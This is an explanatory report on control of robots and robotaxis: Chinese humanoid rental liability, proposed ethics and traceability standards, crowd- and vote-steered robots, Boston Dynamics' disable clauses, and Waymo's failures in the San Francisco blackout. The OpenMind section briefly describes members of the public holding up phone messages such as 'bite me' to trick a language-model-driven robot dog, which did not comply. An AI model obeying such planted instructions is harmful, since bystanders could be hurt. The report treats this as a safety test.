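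Rents have fallen much faster than the cost of service. 虎嗅网's *人形机器人日租较年初下跌七成，厂商加速铺渠道但交付与运维瓶颈凸显* (2026) argues that the business can grow efficiently only if engineers can gradually stop accompanying the robots. As long as each order needs new programming and a crew on site, every extra robot adds almost as much work as the last. Li's *Robot rentals set path for mass-market adoption* (2026) also describes the one-technician-per-robot model as a drag on profits.

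Some firms already offer "bare rental", where the customer gets the robot without an operator. The renter takes over the engineer's powers to command, stop and override the robot, but may never have held the controller. This gives the renter real control, as a NEO owner has when steering the robot personally. Passers-by are worse off, because the person at the controls has less training and is probably also busy running the event.

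A rental firm could also employ fewer engineers, with each one watching several robots at once or working remotely. A remote engineer would see the crowd only through cameras and would need a working connection to stop the robot, and a parent in the crowd would have no one nearby to alert.

Bare rental, in which no engineer comes with the robot, also means one fewer witness if the robot is damaged. 法治日报's *机器人租赁纠纷频发，责任如何认定* (2026) describes a customer in Hunan who rented a humanoid this way in October 2025 and returned it with a jammed arm joint. The owner, a Mr Zeng, kept part of the deposit to pay for the repair. The customer said the joint had been stiff on delivery and sued. Zeng had too little evidence and gave all the money back. An engineer on site could have described how the customer used the robot, although one employed by Zeng would not have been a neutral witness.

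### Who answers when a robot hits someone

In March 2026 four humanoids were performing in a shopping centre in Linyi, in eastern China. Staff had put up a cordon and repeatedly warned people to keep back, but some children climbed over it to touch the robots. One robot, in the middle of a martial arts routine, struck a boy with its leg and injured him. Liu Xiaocheng, whose firm rented out the robots, told 法治日报 that once a robot has received its command, it can't stop the routine in time. The firm paid all the boy's medical costs.

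This case weakens the argument that an engineer on site makes a rented robot safe. An engineer who had seen the boy at once might still have been unable to help him. Any two-legged robot is hard to stop, including a humanoid kicking on one leg. The cordon was the better protection, but it failed because children ignored it.

Engineers also make mistakes. At a school in Wuhan in May 2026, an operator accidentally switched a robot into damping mode as it was getting up. It fell and broke its camera, and the rental firm paid for the repair. Conditions at the site can also cause accidents. At a restaurant opening in Hangzhou in December 2025, a humanoid lost its balance on a red carpet, fell and smashed a drinks machine. The rental firm said it had warned the organiser to provide a level floor, while the organiser blamed the operator. Their contract did not cover the question, and they shared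 the loss.

Zhang Li, a law professor at Southwest University of Political Science and Law, explained to 法治日报 how Chinese law would usually assign responsibility. A firm that sends an operator is providing a service as well as a machine. Under Article 1191 of the Civil Code, an employer is liable for harm that its staff cause in their work, and can recover the money from an employee who acted deliberately or with gross negligence. If the main cause was a slippery floor or a missing barrier, the organiser usually bears most of the liability. The maker is liable for defects in design or manufacture and for failing to explain the robot's limits. Xu Ying, a senior partner at the Beijing law firm Jingdu, told the newspaper that when several causes combine, the parties may share the cost according to fault and how much each contributed. If their shares are hard to separate, they may split the cost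 equally, or each may be liable for the full amount, with a right to recover part of it from the others.

The Linyi accident could involve all of these parties, since a barrier failed to keep a child out and a robot could not interrupt its kick, but the rental firm paid everything. Liu says that contracts in his business seldom cover more than payment and the length of the show, and that rental firms tend to accept full responsibility to keep their customers. This is convenient for the injured person, because one company pays without a long argument. But makers, who are best placed to design routines that can stop safely, may never have to pay for injuries caused by leaving that out.

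In 古月's *机器人“时薪”暴跌七成，租赁市场告别猎奇红利* (2026), the commentator Gao Chengfei advises business customers to put much more in the contract, including who owns the data, how much compensation the parties can claim and how quickly a replacement robot must arrive. Those terms would protect the renter and the rental firm, but guests sign nothing and have to rely on the law or on somebody's insurance.

Insurance is growing from almost nothing. Qingtian Rent's chief executive, Li Yiyan, says the platform requires cover for every robot. *机器人租赁火了 保险如何兜住商业化风险？* (冷, 2026) describes a policy from the state-owned insurer PICC that covers damage to the robot and harm to third parties. A competitor, CPIC, sells cover by the day, week or month. In April 2026 PICC paid Qingtian Rent 5,976.87 yuan after a robot tipped over and damaged its camera, in what the insurer called China's first claim of this kind. Other claims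 followed, but by mid-May the total was just over 10,000 yuan, according to CafeF's *Chỉ một cú ngã “vô tình”, lần đầu tiên robot Trung Quốc*.

The first payout went to the robot's owner, so it gives little indication of how insurers would treat a badly injured passer-by. The insurance scholar Zhao Ming pointed out in 陳's *首張「保險+租賃」保單落地！中國機器人保險市場迎爆發式成長* that there was no court precedent for a robot's fall as of January 2026. Most of the rental firms that 法治日报 contacted did not know how to insure a robot. Compulsory third-party cover, like that for cars, would help bystanders more than better contracts, because it would pay them even when the firm was small or the customer had rented the robot without an engineer.

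### What the proposed ethics standard gives users and bystanders

The mandatory ethics standard that China's industry ministry proposed on 2 December 2026 is at a very early stage. From 3 to 9 December, the ministry took public comments on whether to develop it and eight other standards for humanoids. Unitree, AgiBot and UBTECH had already helped with the drafting, according to CNN's reporting in 聯合新聞網's *怕人類愛上機器人？*. 72news.ru's *Китай решил запретить роботам вызывать у людей эмоциональную зависимость* (2026) says each standard is allowed 18 months, so a finished text may not appear until mid-2028.

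*我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求* (周 and 张, 2026), Xinhua's report on the ministry's notice, lists the main requirements. A robot would have to constantly remind users that it is a machine and have a one-touch switch for its emotional mode. Users would have to actively confirm any intimate physical contact, and the robot could not encourage emotional dependence. Makers would have to obtain informed consent for data, protect people automatically in private settings, and encrypt biometric data such as faces. They would also have to delete stored data on time and irreversibly destroy whatever remains when they scrap the robot.

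Many of these protections are designed as if the person near the robot were its user, but when a humanoid is rented for a wedding, almost no one in the room is its user.

| Proposed requirement | Renter or other user | Guest or passer-by |
|---|---|---|
| Constant reminder that it is a robot | Yes | Yes, if they can see or hear it |
| Active confirmation before intimate contact | Yes | Unclear: the summary mentions only users |
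| One-touch switch for emotional mode | Yes | Only if they can reach and use it |
| Ban on encouraging dependence | Yes | Yes, though a short meeting carries little risk |
| Informed consent to data processing | Yes | Unclear |
| Protection in private settings, encryption and deletion | Yes | Yes, without having to ask |
| Stop right | Not in the summary | Not in the summary |

Suppose the couple hires a humanoid to greet and hug their guests. If the couple counts as the user, they could confirm the hugs in advance, even for an aunt who does not want one. The final standard could prevent this by requiring confirmation from the person the robot is about to touch. This would give bystanders a veto, which is sensible because a refusal affects only the person refusing.

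Data deletion raises a similar issue. A rented humanoid may film guests at hundreds of events before its owner scraps it, so destroying its data only then would be late for most of them. The deadline for routine deletion will matter more. For rental robots, it could reasonably be the end of each job, with an exception for recordings of accidents. AgiBot would lose some training data as a result, since PYMNTS describes rentals as a source of such data for the company's next generation of robots.

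The proposal fits companion robots better than performers. So do guidelines that China's science ministry issued on 30 November, under which developers should assess how attached people may become to a companion robot and how hard they may find parting with it. Geekweek's *Chiny zakazują miłości do robotów. Koniec wirtualnych romansów z maszynami* (2026) adds that developers should not treat long use or a strong bond as a measure of success. None of this would have helped the boy in Linyi, but the mechanical safety standard, one of the other eight the ministry proposed, might do more for children like him, particularly if it required routines that can stop partway.

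Industry bodies in Shanghai had already asked makers in July 2024, through voluntary guidelines, to protect human safety and dignity, prepare for emergencies and train users to operate humanoids lawfully. Training matters particularly in bare rental, where the renter takes over the engineer's job, but the guidelines don't oblige firms that compete on price to provide it.

### An identity number for each robot

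The ministry's proposal would also give every humanoid a unique code that nobody can alter. In June 2026 a standards committee under the ministry launched a platform in Beijing to record each robot's life, from development and sale to repair and recycling. Beijing Municipal Government's *China's First Full-Lifecycle Management Service Platform for Humanoid Robots Launched in Beijing* (2026) describes the planned 29-character number: two characters for the country, four for the company, six for the model and 17 for the individual robot. According to 周's *国家人形机器人产业标准体系建设指南将公开征求意* (2026), a national plan for humanoid standards, which the ministry opened for comment in August, also covers identity codes and how to read them.

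The Beijing government says the platform will make regulation more precise, reduce companies' costs and establish clear accountability. Regulators would gain the most, because if a model proved dangerous they could find out how many units existed and order their repair or withdrawal. That is hard while robots pass between makers, platforms, rental firms and second-hand buyers.

Owners and insurers would benefit too. When Qingtian Rent filed an insurance claim for its fallen robot, it gave PICC the serial number and the time and place of the accident. Good repair records might have settled the argument in Hunan over whether the arm joint was stiff before the customer got the robot.

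The number itself would be much less useful to passers-by. It identifies the maker and the machine, but doesn't show who was renting the robot, who held the controller or whether anyone pressed stop. An injured person would need those facts to decide whom to hold responsible. The platform might eventually store some of them, but neither its published description nor Xinhua's account of the proposal includes a right for bystanders to see the records.

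A car's number plate is more useful to an injured pedestrian than a humanoid's code is to an injured guest. Ordinary people usually can't look up a car's owner, but they can read the plate from the pavement and give it to the police or an insurer. If a humanoid's code were as easy to read, and the rental firm had to hand over the robot's log after an accident, an injured guest could use them to bring a claim. Without a readable code and access to the log, traceability mainly gives the state more power, and the public benefits only when officials choose to act.

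## Robots steered by crowds and by votes

People near a rented humanoid, or in a house with a NEO, usually can't tell the robot what to do unless they are paying for it. A few projects, however, have let anyone with an internet connection command a robot. In some, the public steers the robot moment by moment. In others, people vote on its next task, or might one day vote on the rules it follows.

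### From a shared garden to a shared vote

In 1995 the roboticist and artist Ken Goldberg and his colleagues at the University of Southern California put an industrial robot arm in the middle of a small flower bed and connected it to the web. Visitors to the Telegarden could look around through a camera on the arm, and registered members could water plants and sow seeds. The garden later moved to the Ars Electronica Center in Linz, Austria, where it ran until 2004. Thousands of people tended it, and the arm carried out their requests one after another instead of combining them. This worked because the plants could go without water for a few more minutes.

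A queue is no use when people want to move the same object at the same moment. In 2000 Goldberg's group, by then at Berkeley, let people on the web push a robot arm around a Ouija board together. Each person moved a mouse, and a server combined the movements into one command. The simplest way to do this is to average them:

u = (u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ) / n

Here uᵢ is the direction and speed that person i asks for, and n is the number of people. If everyone is aiming for the same spot and their mistakes are independent, the average command's typical error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so the average of a hundred people's commands is about ten times as precise as one person's command. Averaging fails when people disagree. If half the crowd wants to pass a pillar on the left and the other half on the right, the average command drives the robot into the pillar.

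Goldberg's next project, the Tele-Actor, used a vote instead. The "robot" was a person wearing a camera and microphone. Participants saw a picture from the camera and a question, such as where to go next, and each placed a marker on part of the picture. They could see one another's markers and move their own until the vote closed. Software then searched for the area where the markers clustered, and the Tele-Actor acted on the result. Goldberg called this spatial dynamic voting. If a pillar stood in the way, such a vote would pick one side to pass it on.

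In 2003, Goldberg, Dezhen Song and Anthony Levandowski published an analysis of where and how strongly the voters agreed. In 2004 the group added a way to score participants by how well they anticipated the majority. Measuring agreement is useful, but a crowd can agree on a bad idea, and rewarding people for guessing the majority might discourage the one voter who has noticed a hazard, such as a wet floor. The Tele-Actor could refuse to walk on that floor, and the engineer who comes with a rented humanoid has the same power to veto a command.

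### Spot's Rampage

In February 2021 MSCHF, an art group in Brooklyn, let the public drive a robot armed with a paintball gun. MSCHF had bought a Spot, a four-legged robot made by Boston Dynamics, for $74,500, mounted the gun on its back and put it in a mock art gallery. Digital Trends' *They strapped a paintball gun onto a Spot robot* explains that for a few hours on 24 February, a website would pick a random visitor every two minutes to drive the robot and fire the gun from a phone or computer.

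Only one person drove at a time, so nobody had to merge conflicting commands. But two-minute turns limited driving to 30 people an hour, so most visitors could only watch. MSCHF said it collected no data on the drivers. Unlike a Telegarden member who drowned somebody's seedlings, a stranger who misused Spot had no account and could just close the browser.

The drivers did not have full control either. A Daily Dot reporter who tried the robot before the event repeatedly tried to ram a stack of boxes. Spot's obstacle detection prevented a head-on collision, although the robot brushed against some objects. It slipped and fell twice on a slick patch of floor and got up by itself both times. Boston Dynamics had in effect built a veto over collisions into the software, but this did not extend to the paintball gun, which MSCHF had added.

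MSCHF wanted to draw attention to how such robots might be used. Its members argued that videos of Spot dancing were making people comfortable with a machine that police and armies would eventually arm. Boston Dynamics publicly condemned any portrayal of its technology that promoted "violence, harm, or intimidation". Michael Perry, its vice president for business development, told Digital Trends that he had suggested having Spot paint pictures with its arm instead. According to MSCHF, the company offered the group two more Spots for free if it removed the gun.

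Persuasion failed, and Boston Dynamics' other options were slow. The BBC's *Spot* reported the company's warning that the event might void the robot's warranty and so end its updates. MSCHF claimed that every Spot contained a "backdoor override". Perry denied that Boston Dynamics could switch off a robot remotely, but said it could revoke the licence of one used illegally or harmfully. The robot could then no longer connect to the company's server for updates and would become inactive. In 2020 he had told the Associated Press, in a story carried by NDTV, that refusing to renew a licence would "eventually" deactivate the machine. Only someone in the gallery or at the controls could have stopped a paintball during a user's two-minute turn.

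Perry also said it was "unclear" whether the project broke the terms of sale. This is surprising because CBS News' *Dog-Like Robot 'Spot' From Boston Dynamics Now On Sale For $75,000* had reported eight months earlier that online buyers had to agree not to arm the robot. The company may have hesitated because its public statement emphasised harm to people and animals, while the project's targets were works of art.

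The event went ahead and ended with Spot malfunctioning, according to The Conversation's *Is Spot a good dog?*. Matt Rayfield, MSCHF's programmer, writes on his project page, *Spot's Rampage*, that the robot "didn't make it very long". Neither source gives a cause. Spot had already fallen twice in a trial and could easily have broken down by itself, so the malfunction is not evidence that Boston Dynamics intervened.

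### What a maker can do after selling or leasing a robot

Boston Dynamics now claims in writing a stronger power than the one Perry described. The *Spot Terms and Conditions of Sale* (2020), as revised in December 2025, give the buyer title to the robot but only a licence for its software. If the buyer intentionally uses Spot as a weapon, or to harm or intimidate a person or animal, the licence ends at once and the company may disable some or all of the robot's functions. The contract does not show how quickly the company could disable a robot in practice.

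The same clause lets Boston Dynamics disable a robot for much less alarming behaviour, such as using it in a home in an "unstructured" way, or buying it for a university at an academic discount and then using it for other work. Many people would accept this power as a way to keep guns off robots, but it also protects the maker's prices. The terms do not require an outside body to confirm the breach first. A buyer who disagrees can go to court in Massachusetts, but the robot may stay disabled in the meantime.

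Leasing gives the maker a different means of control. Robert Playter, as chief executive of Boston Dynamics, told IEEE Spectrum that the company could repossess leased robots if customers used them violently, according to Futurism. The company's *Spot Terms and Conditions of Lease* (2023, revised December 2025) supports this. Boston Dynamics keeps title to the robot throughout the lease, and can treat a material breach, or credible information that the customer intends one, as a default. It must generally give ten days' written notice before using its remedies, but the repossession clause lets it collect the robot without notice or court action.

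The lease is also stricter about who may drive. Customers may let only authorised people use Spot, and only after adequate training, so Spot's Rampage would break today's lease even without the paintball gun. Customers also may not sublet without written consent, which would rule out the chains of brokers found in China's rental market unless Boston Dynamics agreed to each sublease. A maker that wants to keep strangers from steering its robots therefore has a good reason to lease them.

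Vice's *Boston Dynamics* defends the opposite arrangement. It takes the company's 2021 statement to mean that Boston Dynamics has no control over a Spot once it has sold it, and welcomes this because companies increasingly use licences to weaken ownership. It points out that John Deere does not denounce farmers who shoot at beer cans from their tractors. This argument is good where the owner bears most of the risk, but weaker for a robot that walks among people who never chose to be near it. A clause that let the maker disable a robot only for weapon use, with a quick appeal to an independent party, would protect those people and leave buyers free to do most other things.

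Contracts can also help the public indirectly. American police forces that buy or lease a Spot must adopt a policy on privacy, surveillance, civil rights and weapons, and publish it before the robot arrives. Residents can't vote on the policy, but they can read it and complain.

### The makers' pledge and the Massachusetts bill

In 2022 six robot companies signed Boston Dynamics' *An Open Letter to the Robotics Industry and our Communities*, promising not to arm their general-purpose mobile robots or the software that runs them, and not to support others in doing so. The signers were Boston Dynamics, Agility Robotics, ANYbotics, Clearpath Robotics, Open Robotics and Unitree. Unitree's signature matters because the company sells so many robots. The companies also agreed to review customers' plans "when possible" and to look into technical features that could reduce the risk.

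The pledge has no penalties, and no one checks compliance. It also does not cover existing technologies that governments use for defence and law enforcement. Ghost Robotics, a competitor that sells four-legged robots to the American military, was not among the six signatories. More importantly for a case like Spot's Rampage, the pledge binds makers, but the person who attaches a gun is usually a customer. MSCHF first described its plan to Boston Dynamics simply as an art project, so reviewing customers' intentions works only if customers are honest.

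The signers asked lawmakers to prohibit misuse, and Massachusetts came close to doing so. Its Responsible Robotics Act, H.5444, would ban making, selling or using armed robots, and using robots to threaten, harass or physically restrain people. According to an article on Mondaq, the ban would not cover federal defence work, defence contractors or the state's National Guard, and the attorney general could grant waivers for purposes such as research and education. Police could use robots for bomb disposal or against imminent threats, but would need a warrant where the constitution requires one and would have to report regularly on their use.

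The bill would also let people harmed by a violation sue for damages or ask a court to stop it. This would give bystanders a power that neither the sale contract nor the pledge provides. They could use it only after a harm or, at best, a threat of one, but they would not have to wait for the maker or a prosecutor to act.

The state's House of Representatives passed the bill by 155 votes to 1. In June 2026 it was before the Senate Committee on Ways and Means, and formal sessions were due to end on 31 July. There seems to be no public confirmation that it passed by then, either alone or as part of the larger economic development bill that supporters saw as another route, so it should not be counted as law. Near-unanimous support in a legislature does not guarantee that a bill becomes law. In California, both chambers approved a similar bill without opposition in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom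 vetoed it because he thought it would restrict police use of robots too much.

### Voting on tasks with tokens

Several researchers want the public to decide what robots should do. *A Framework for Collective Robot Control* (Duguleană, Duguleană and colleagues, 2025) proposes running robots like a *decentralized autonomous organization* (DAO), whose members make decisions by voting through programs on a blockchain, a public record that many computers keep jointly. The programs, called smart contracts, carry out the result automatically. Members usually hold tokens, and each member's voting power depends on how many they hold.

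In the proposed system, a smart contract lists the actions available to the robot at a given time and gives each a cost in tokens. People vote through a web application that also shows what the robot's sensors detect. The contract ranks the actions, and another program passes the winner to the robot. In simplified form, the score of action i is

Sᵢ = Σⱼ Dᵢⱼ vⱼ

where Dᵢⱼ is 1 if person j chooses action i and 0 otherwise, and vⱼ is that person's voting power. Suppose 60 hotel guests with one token each want the robot to carry luggage, and a drinks company with 100 tokens wants it to hand out samples at the bar. The samples win by 100 to 60.

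Duguleană and colleagues say that any stakeholder could take part, including individuals, companies, public bodies and charities, but in practice a stakeholder without tokens has no say. There is a case for this among people who paid for a robot together, since shareholders also vote in proportion to what they own. It makes much less sense in hospitals, where the researchers suggest that patients, relatives, doctors and insurers could vote on treatment and discharge, because an insurer could afford a lot of tokens.

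The design does not prevent vote buying. Its security features protect the record of votes from tampering, but the tokens follow a common standard, ERC-20, whose main function is to let people transfer tokens, so somebody who wants to win can buy more before the vote. The public record may also make bribery easier, because the briber can check that a bribed voter voted as agreed. A secret ballot with one vote per verified person would make both buying tokens and bribing voters harder, but somebody would have to verify the voters, and the system would again rely on a central authority.

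Voting also takes time, partly because a blockchain transaction does not become irreversible immediately. The researchers list typical waits of an hour for Bitcoin, 78 seconds to 15 minutes for Ethereum, and 0.1 to 1.3 seconds for Avalanche, one of the fast networks they recommend. In 78 seconds, a robot walking at one metre per second would cover 78 metres. A faster network only speeds up the recording of votes. People would still need time to assess the situation and decide, whereas a G1 can stop within about a second. These delays make the suggestion of collective robotic surgery hard to take seriously, unless people vote before the operation.

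For slower decisions, such as which aisle a warehouse robot should restock first, the delay would hardly matter. Whoever writes the list of actions still has a great deal of power, because nobody can vote for an action that isn't listed, such as staying in the charging dock. Duguleană and colleagues describe uses in factories, warehouses, hospitals and disaster areas, but report no trial with a robot, so it remains unknown whether people would keep voting on a robot's tasks week after week.

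### Putting the rules on a public ledger

OpenMind, a San Francisco startup that makes software for robots, would put a robot's rules on a blockchain and leave individual tasks to its AI. *A Paragraph is All It Takes* (Zhong, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) describes a trial of this on Unitree's four-legged Go2. One AI model described what the camera saw in plain English, and another turned speech into text. The software merged their output about once a second. It added plain-English rules downloaded from the Ethereum blockchain and sent everything to a language model, which chose a simple command such as "turn left" or "stretch".

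The rules are instructions to the language model and do not physically block any action. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that the rules strongly influence the robot's actions but do not determine them. The researchers usually ran the model at a setting that allows different answers to the same input, so a robot could obey a rule several times and then break it.

A robot given instructions in words may not move as intended. The researchers told the model to behave like a friendly dog and gave it distance readings so that it would avoid obstacles, but the robot turned towards them. When the model was asked why, its answer, in the role of a dog, was that it wanted to sniff them. The researchers fixed this by adding context to the readings, for instance that a person nearby looked scared. Members of the public also tried to trick the robots by holding up phones with messages such as "bite me",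 but the robots did not comply. Zhong and colleagues report consistently safe behaviour, but they do not give the number of trials or compare the results with those of a robot that lacked the rules. The language model itself, rather than the rules, may have been responsible for much of the good behaviour.

In *How do you trust a robot you've never met?*, Liphardt (2025), OpenMind's founder and chief executive, argues that public rules build trust because anyone can read and verify them, whereas a company could quietly change rules in a private database. This helps bystanders, who normally cannot find out what instructions a robot has been given. A parent could look up the rules for a tutoring robot before leaving a child with it.

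Being able to read the rules does not give people a vote on them. Liphardt calls the rules "immutable", but Zhong and colleagues explain that they can be updated, with every earlier version kept on record. They suggest that people and robots could "in principle" use cryptographic voting to propose and change rules, but they do not define an electorate, so who may update the rules remains an open question. Without a voting system, there is also no protection against vote buying yet. One method they mention requires several keyholders to sign a change. This would prevent one person from rewriting the rules alone, but somebody would still have to choose the keyholders, and a briber would need to win over only enough of them to sign.

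Slow voting is much less of a problem for rules than for tasks, since people can settle rules long before the robot meets a child or a staircase. Delay matters again when a rule turns out to be dangerous and needs correcting. Liphardt says the robots download their rules when they start up, so a correction might not reach a running robot until somebody restarts it. A poorly worded rule would also affect every robot that uses it. Liphardt's own example is Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics. The second law requires a robot to obey human orders unless this would lead to harm, but it does not specify which humans. Taken literally, it would let any passer-by send a hotel's robot into the street.

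### Which decisions suit a crowd

The table compares the three kinds of public control.

| | Steering in real time | Voting on tasks | Voting on rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | Ouija board, Spot's Rampage | Tele-Actor, token voting | OpenMind's ledger, if it adds votes |
| Time available | Often under a second | Seconds to days | Days to months |
| Reach of a bad decision | One movement | One task | Every task until someone changes the rule |
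| Remaining safeguard | Obstacle detection, or a person on site | Whoever carries out the task | The AI model's reading of the rule |
| Tried with the public | Yes | Yes, with a person in place of the robot | No |

The evidence best supports letting people vote on a robot's tasks, as long as someone competent carries out the decision and may refuse. The Tele-Actor worked this way, and its voters chose from a few options and had time to change their minds. Nobody seems to have tested this properly with a robot that could hurt people. Residents of a block of flats could still try it cheaply by voting each evening on the next day's chores, from a list that the operator has already checked for safety. The majority required should depend partly on how many households share the robot.

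Real-time steering by a crowd has worked as entertainment, in places where mistakes could do little harm. The Ouija board could not hurt anyone, and Spot's drivers fired paint inside a gallery. These events do not justify letting anyone online steer a heavy humanoid in a busy lobby. If many people want to drive a robot, taking turns is safer than averaging their commands, and each driver should have an account and some training.

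Voting on rules may be the most useful of the three, because it gives people time to think and could protect those who never use the robot. It is still only an idea, and trying it would require a defined electorate, perhaps a civic board to draft the rules, and software that enforces the most important rules instead of just putting them in a language model's prompt.

Online votes also tend to give power to people far from the robot. Someone on another continent could fire Spot's gun without any risk of being hit, while a technician in the gallery was at risk. People in the same room as the robot should therefore have more say over safety than those watching on a screen, and they should be able to stop it without waiting for a vote.

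## Driverless taxis in California: firefighters, police and remote staff

California gives emergency workers legal power over driverless taxis that they neither own nor hailed. Since 1 July 2026, firefighters, police officers and emergency dispatchers have been able to make a company stop or move its taxi, and to order a whole fleet out of an area. Members of the public don't have this power, even if a taxi is blocking their driveway.

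Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company Alphabet, runs most of these taxis. It has more than 1,000 in Los Angeles, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026). The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a briefing for a June hearing, reports that Waymo was making over a million passenger trips a month in the state by September 2025. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether the company's cars may drive without anyone at the wheel, and the state's Public Utilities Commission decides whether it may carry paying passengers.

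California's rules distinguish remote drivers, who operate the car from a distance, from remote assistants, who only give it information, advice or a new goal. Waymo relies on assistants. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) explains that when a car is unsure, the assistant sends it a signal about the safest action, and the car then usually proceeds.

| Party | Command power | Stop right | Veto | Override | Update power |
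|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passenger (user) | Chooses the destination | By request | By cancelling the ride | None | None |
| Remote assistant | Advice and new goals | Yes | Yes, when the car asks for confirmation | Limited: no direct driving | None |
| Waymo (maker and operator) | Yes | Yes, over the whole fleet | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Police and firefighters | In an emergency, through remote staff | Through remote staff, or by hand in some cars | Can close an area to the fleet | By hand in some cars | None |
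| State agencies | None | By immediate restriction | By refusing a permit | None | Can demand corrections |
| City government | None | Only through its emergency staff | None | None | None |
| Resident or other road user | None | None | None | None | None |

### Blocked streets, traffic cones and the end of Cruise

Autonomous cars have carried passengers in California since 2021, mostly in San Francisco, where they soon began stopping in the middle of the road. In January 2023 the county's transportation authority asked the Public Utilities Commission to reject Waymo's request to operate commercially throughout the city. The authority cited emergency calls about cars that had blocked traffic for minutes or hours.

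By August 2023, San Francisco had recorded almost 600 unexpected stops by driverless cars, according to the city's *Driverless AV Safety and First Responders* (2023). The fire department had also filed about 50 reports that year of driverless cars interfering with its work. Cruise, owned by General Motors, and Waymo did not disclose their own counts. The city's count is hard to interpret because most of the reports came from late at night, when few people were around to notice, and many witnesses would not think of calling 911. The fire department's reports are better evidence because its crews saw the problem while working.

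Activists discovered that year that they could immobilise a car by putting a traffic cone on its bonnet. In effect, they took a right to stop the cars that nobody had granted them. Anyone could use the method without training, but it left another car stuck in the road.

In August 2023 the commission let Cruise sell rides around the clock. Within days its cars had blocked emergency crews and stalled at junctions, and one had collided with a fire engine. The DMV's only formal options were to suspend or revoke the company's permit, but it instead negotiated a voluntary 50% cut in the fleet.

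On 2 October a hit-and-run driver knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise car. The car stopped, then drove on and dragged the pedestrian 20 feet. The DMV suspended Cruise's permit after claims that the company had shown officials a video of the crash but paused it before the dragging. Cruise never regained permission to operate without a driver, and General Motors later gave up the taxi service.

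These cases show that whether a taxi should move or stay still depends on what is around it. It has to move if it is in front of a fire engine, but must stay still if a person is underneath it. People at the scene can usually tell which situation it is, which is a good reason to give them some power over the car.

### The power cut of December 2025

San Francisco's public safety officials complained to the state legislature, which passed AB 1777 in 2024. The law's provisions for emergency crews did not take effect until July 2026, and the city's worst robotaxi failure happened in the meantime.

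On 20 December 2025 a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark across the city. Waymo's software treats a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. It may also send a remote assistant a request to confirm that going ahead is safe, a precaution that dates from the early days of the service. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day but sent so many confirmation requests at once that a backlog built up. Cars waited at junctions for answers, adding to the congestion.

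The confirmation request gives the assistant a veto, and the car treats silence as a refusal. That is sensible for one puzzled car on a quiet street, but it can stop hundreds of cars when they are all puzzled by the same thing. Suppose N cars each ask for help r times an hour, each request takes an assistant s minutes, and c assistants are on duty. The queue grows whenever

N × r × s > 60c

Just over 800 Waymos entered the area affected by the power cut between noon and 11 p.m., and the company has about 70 remote assistants in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines, according to The Voice of San Francisco. If all 800 cars had been there together, all 70 assistants had been on duty and each request had taken one minute, the team could have handled about five requests per car per hour. The real limit was probably different, since the assistants also serve other cities, and Waymo has not disclosed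 its ratio of remote staff to cars. A small team can look after a large fleet on a normal day because cars need help at different times, but in a power cut many need it at once.

In a filing to the Public Utilities Commission, Waymo reported 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in which a car could not proceed without outside help. More than 96% ended with the car driving on by itself. The SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports that people had to retrieve the cars by hand in at least 63 cases. It also reports that at least three cars directly hindered emergency services, delaying an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation.

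Mary Ellen Carroll, San Francisco's director of emergency management, says in KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* that the city's dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for emergency crews 31 times and that one staff member spent 53 minutes on hold. When Mayor Daniel Lurie then contacted the company's executives, he got through almost immediately. A mayor's phone call is a poor substitute for a working hotline, since it can't deal with many cars at once and most towns would have less influence.

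Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m. It told a city hearing in March 2026 that it had kept driving so that passengers could finish their trips, and that the electricity company's estimates of when power would return had been too optimistic. Parking the fleet was also complicated because, as Stanford CIS, an internet law centre at Stanford University, points out, some robotaxis were blocking others. Someone may have had to free them in the right order, which is difficult if the software and the remote staff handle each car separately.

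### Fixing the bottleneck

The company could hire more assistants, or change what a car does when nobody answers, for example by having it pull out of the traffic lane. Waymo's main technical fix was a fleet update intended to reduce the number of requests. It gives cars information about regional power cuts so that they cross junctions more decisively when the traffic lights are out. Waymo also promised better emergency procedures and more training for the people who answer the hotline.

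It makes sense for the cars to ask less often if the assistants nearly always approved. Waymo's account does not include how often the assistants told a car to wait, which outsiders would need to know to judge the change. The update also moves a decision from a person watching one junction to the engineers who write software for every junction. If the engineers have misjudged when it is safe to go, many cars could make the same mistake on the same evening.

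Supervisor Bilal Mahmood, a member of the city's legislature, asked how Waymo could justify relying on staff in the Philippines during an emergency. The distance may matter less than he implied, because an assistant in Arizona also sees a San Francisco junction only through the car's sensors. Staff numbers, and whether the assistants know what is happening in the city, probably matter more. However, Californian investigators would find it harder to question someone abroad.

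The state allows remote staff to be based overseas. Remote drivers and assistants need a valid driving licence, and the DMV has told the Assembly that a foreign one counts. Remote drivers must also have held theirs for three years. Both kinds of staff must be able to immobilise the car and follow instructions from emergency crews. The rules limit the hours of remote drivers of heavy lorries but not of taxis, even though ordinary taxi drivers in California must take a six-hour break after 12 hours of driving.

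Philip Koopman, a computer engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, argues in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that after the response to a blackout went wrong, regulators would be "derelict" not to require proof that the companies can handle an earthquake. An earthquake could cut power, damage the phone network and block roads at the same time, so the remote staff might be unreachable when the cars most needed them.

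### The rules now in force

*California AB 1777 (Autonomous vehicles)* (2024) set out the new powers, and the DMV adopted detailed regulations on 28 April 2026. The parts on emergency crews and traffic violations have applied since 1 July.

| Power | Who may use it | Deadline | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone line to remote staff | Dispatchers, police, firefighters and other emergency officials | Answer within 30 seconds | Depends on the company having enough staff |
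| Voice link in the car | Emergency officials near the car | Answer within 30 seconds | The same |
| Manual override | Police and firefighters | None | Only in cars that have an override system |
| Order to clear or avoid an area | Emergency officials | Company instructs its fleet within two minutes | Emergencies only |
| Notice of noncompliance | Police | Company tells the DMV within 72 hours, or 24 if the officer marks it urgent | No set penalty |
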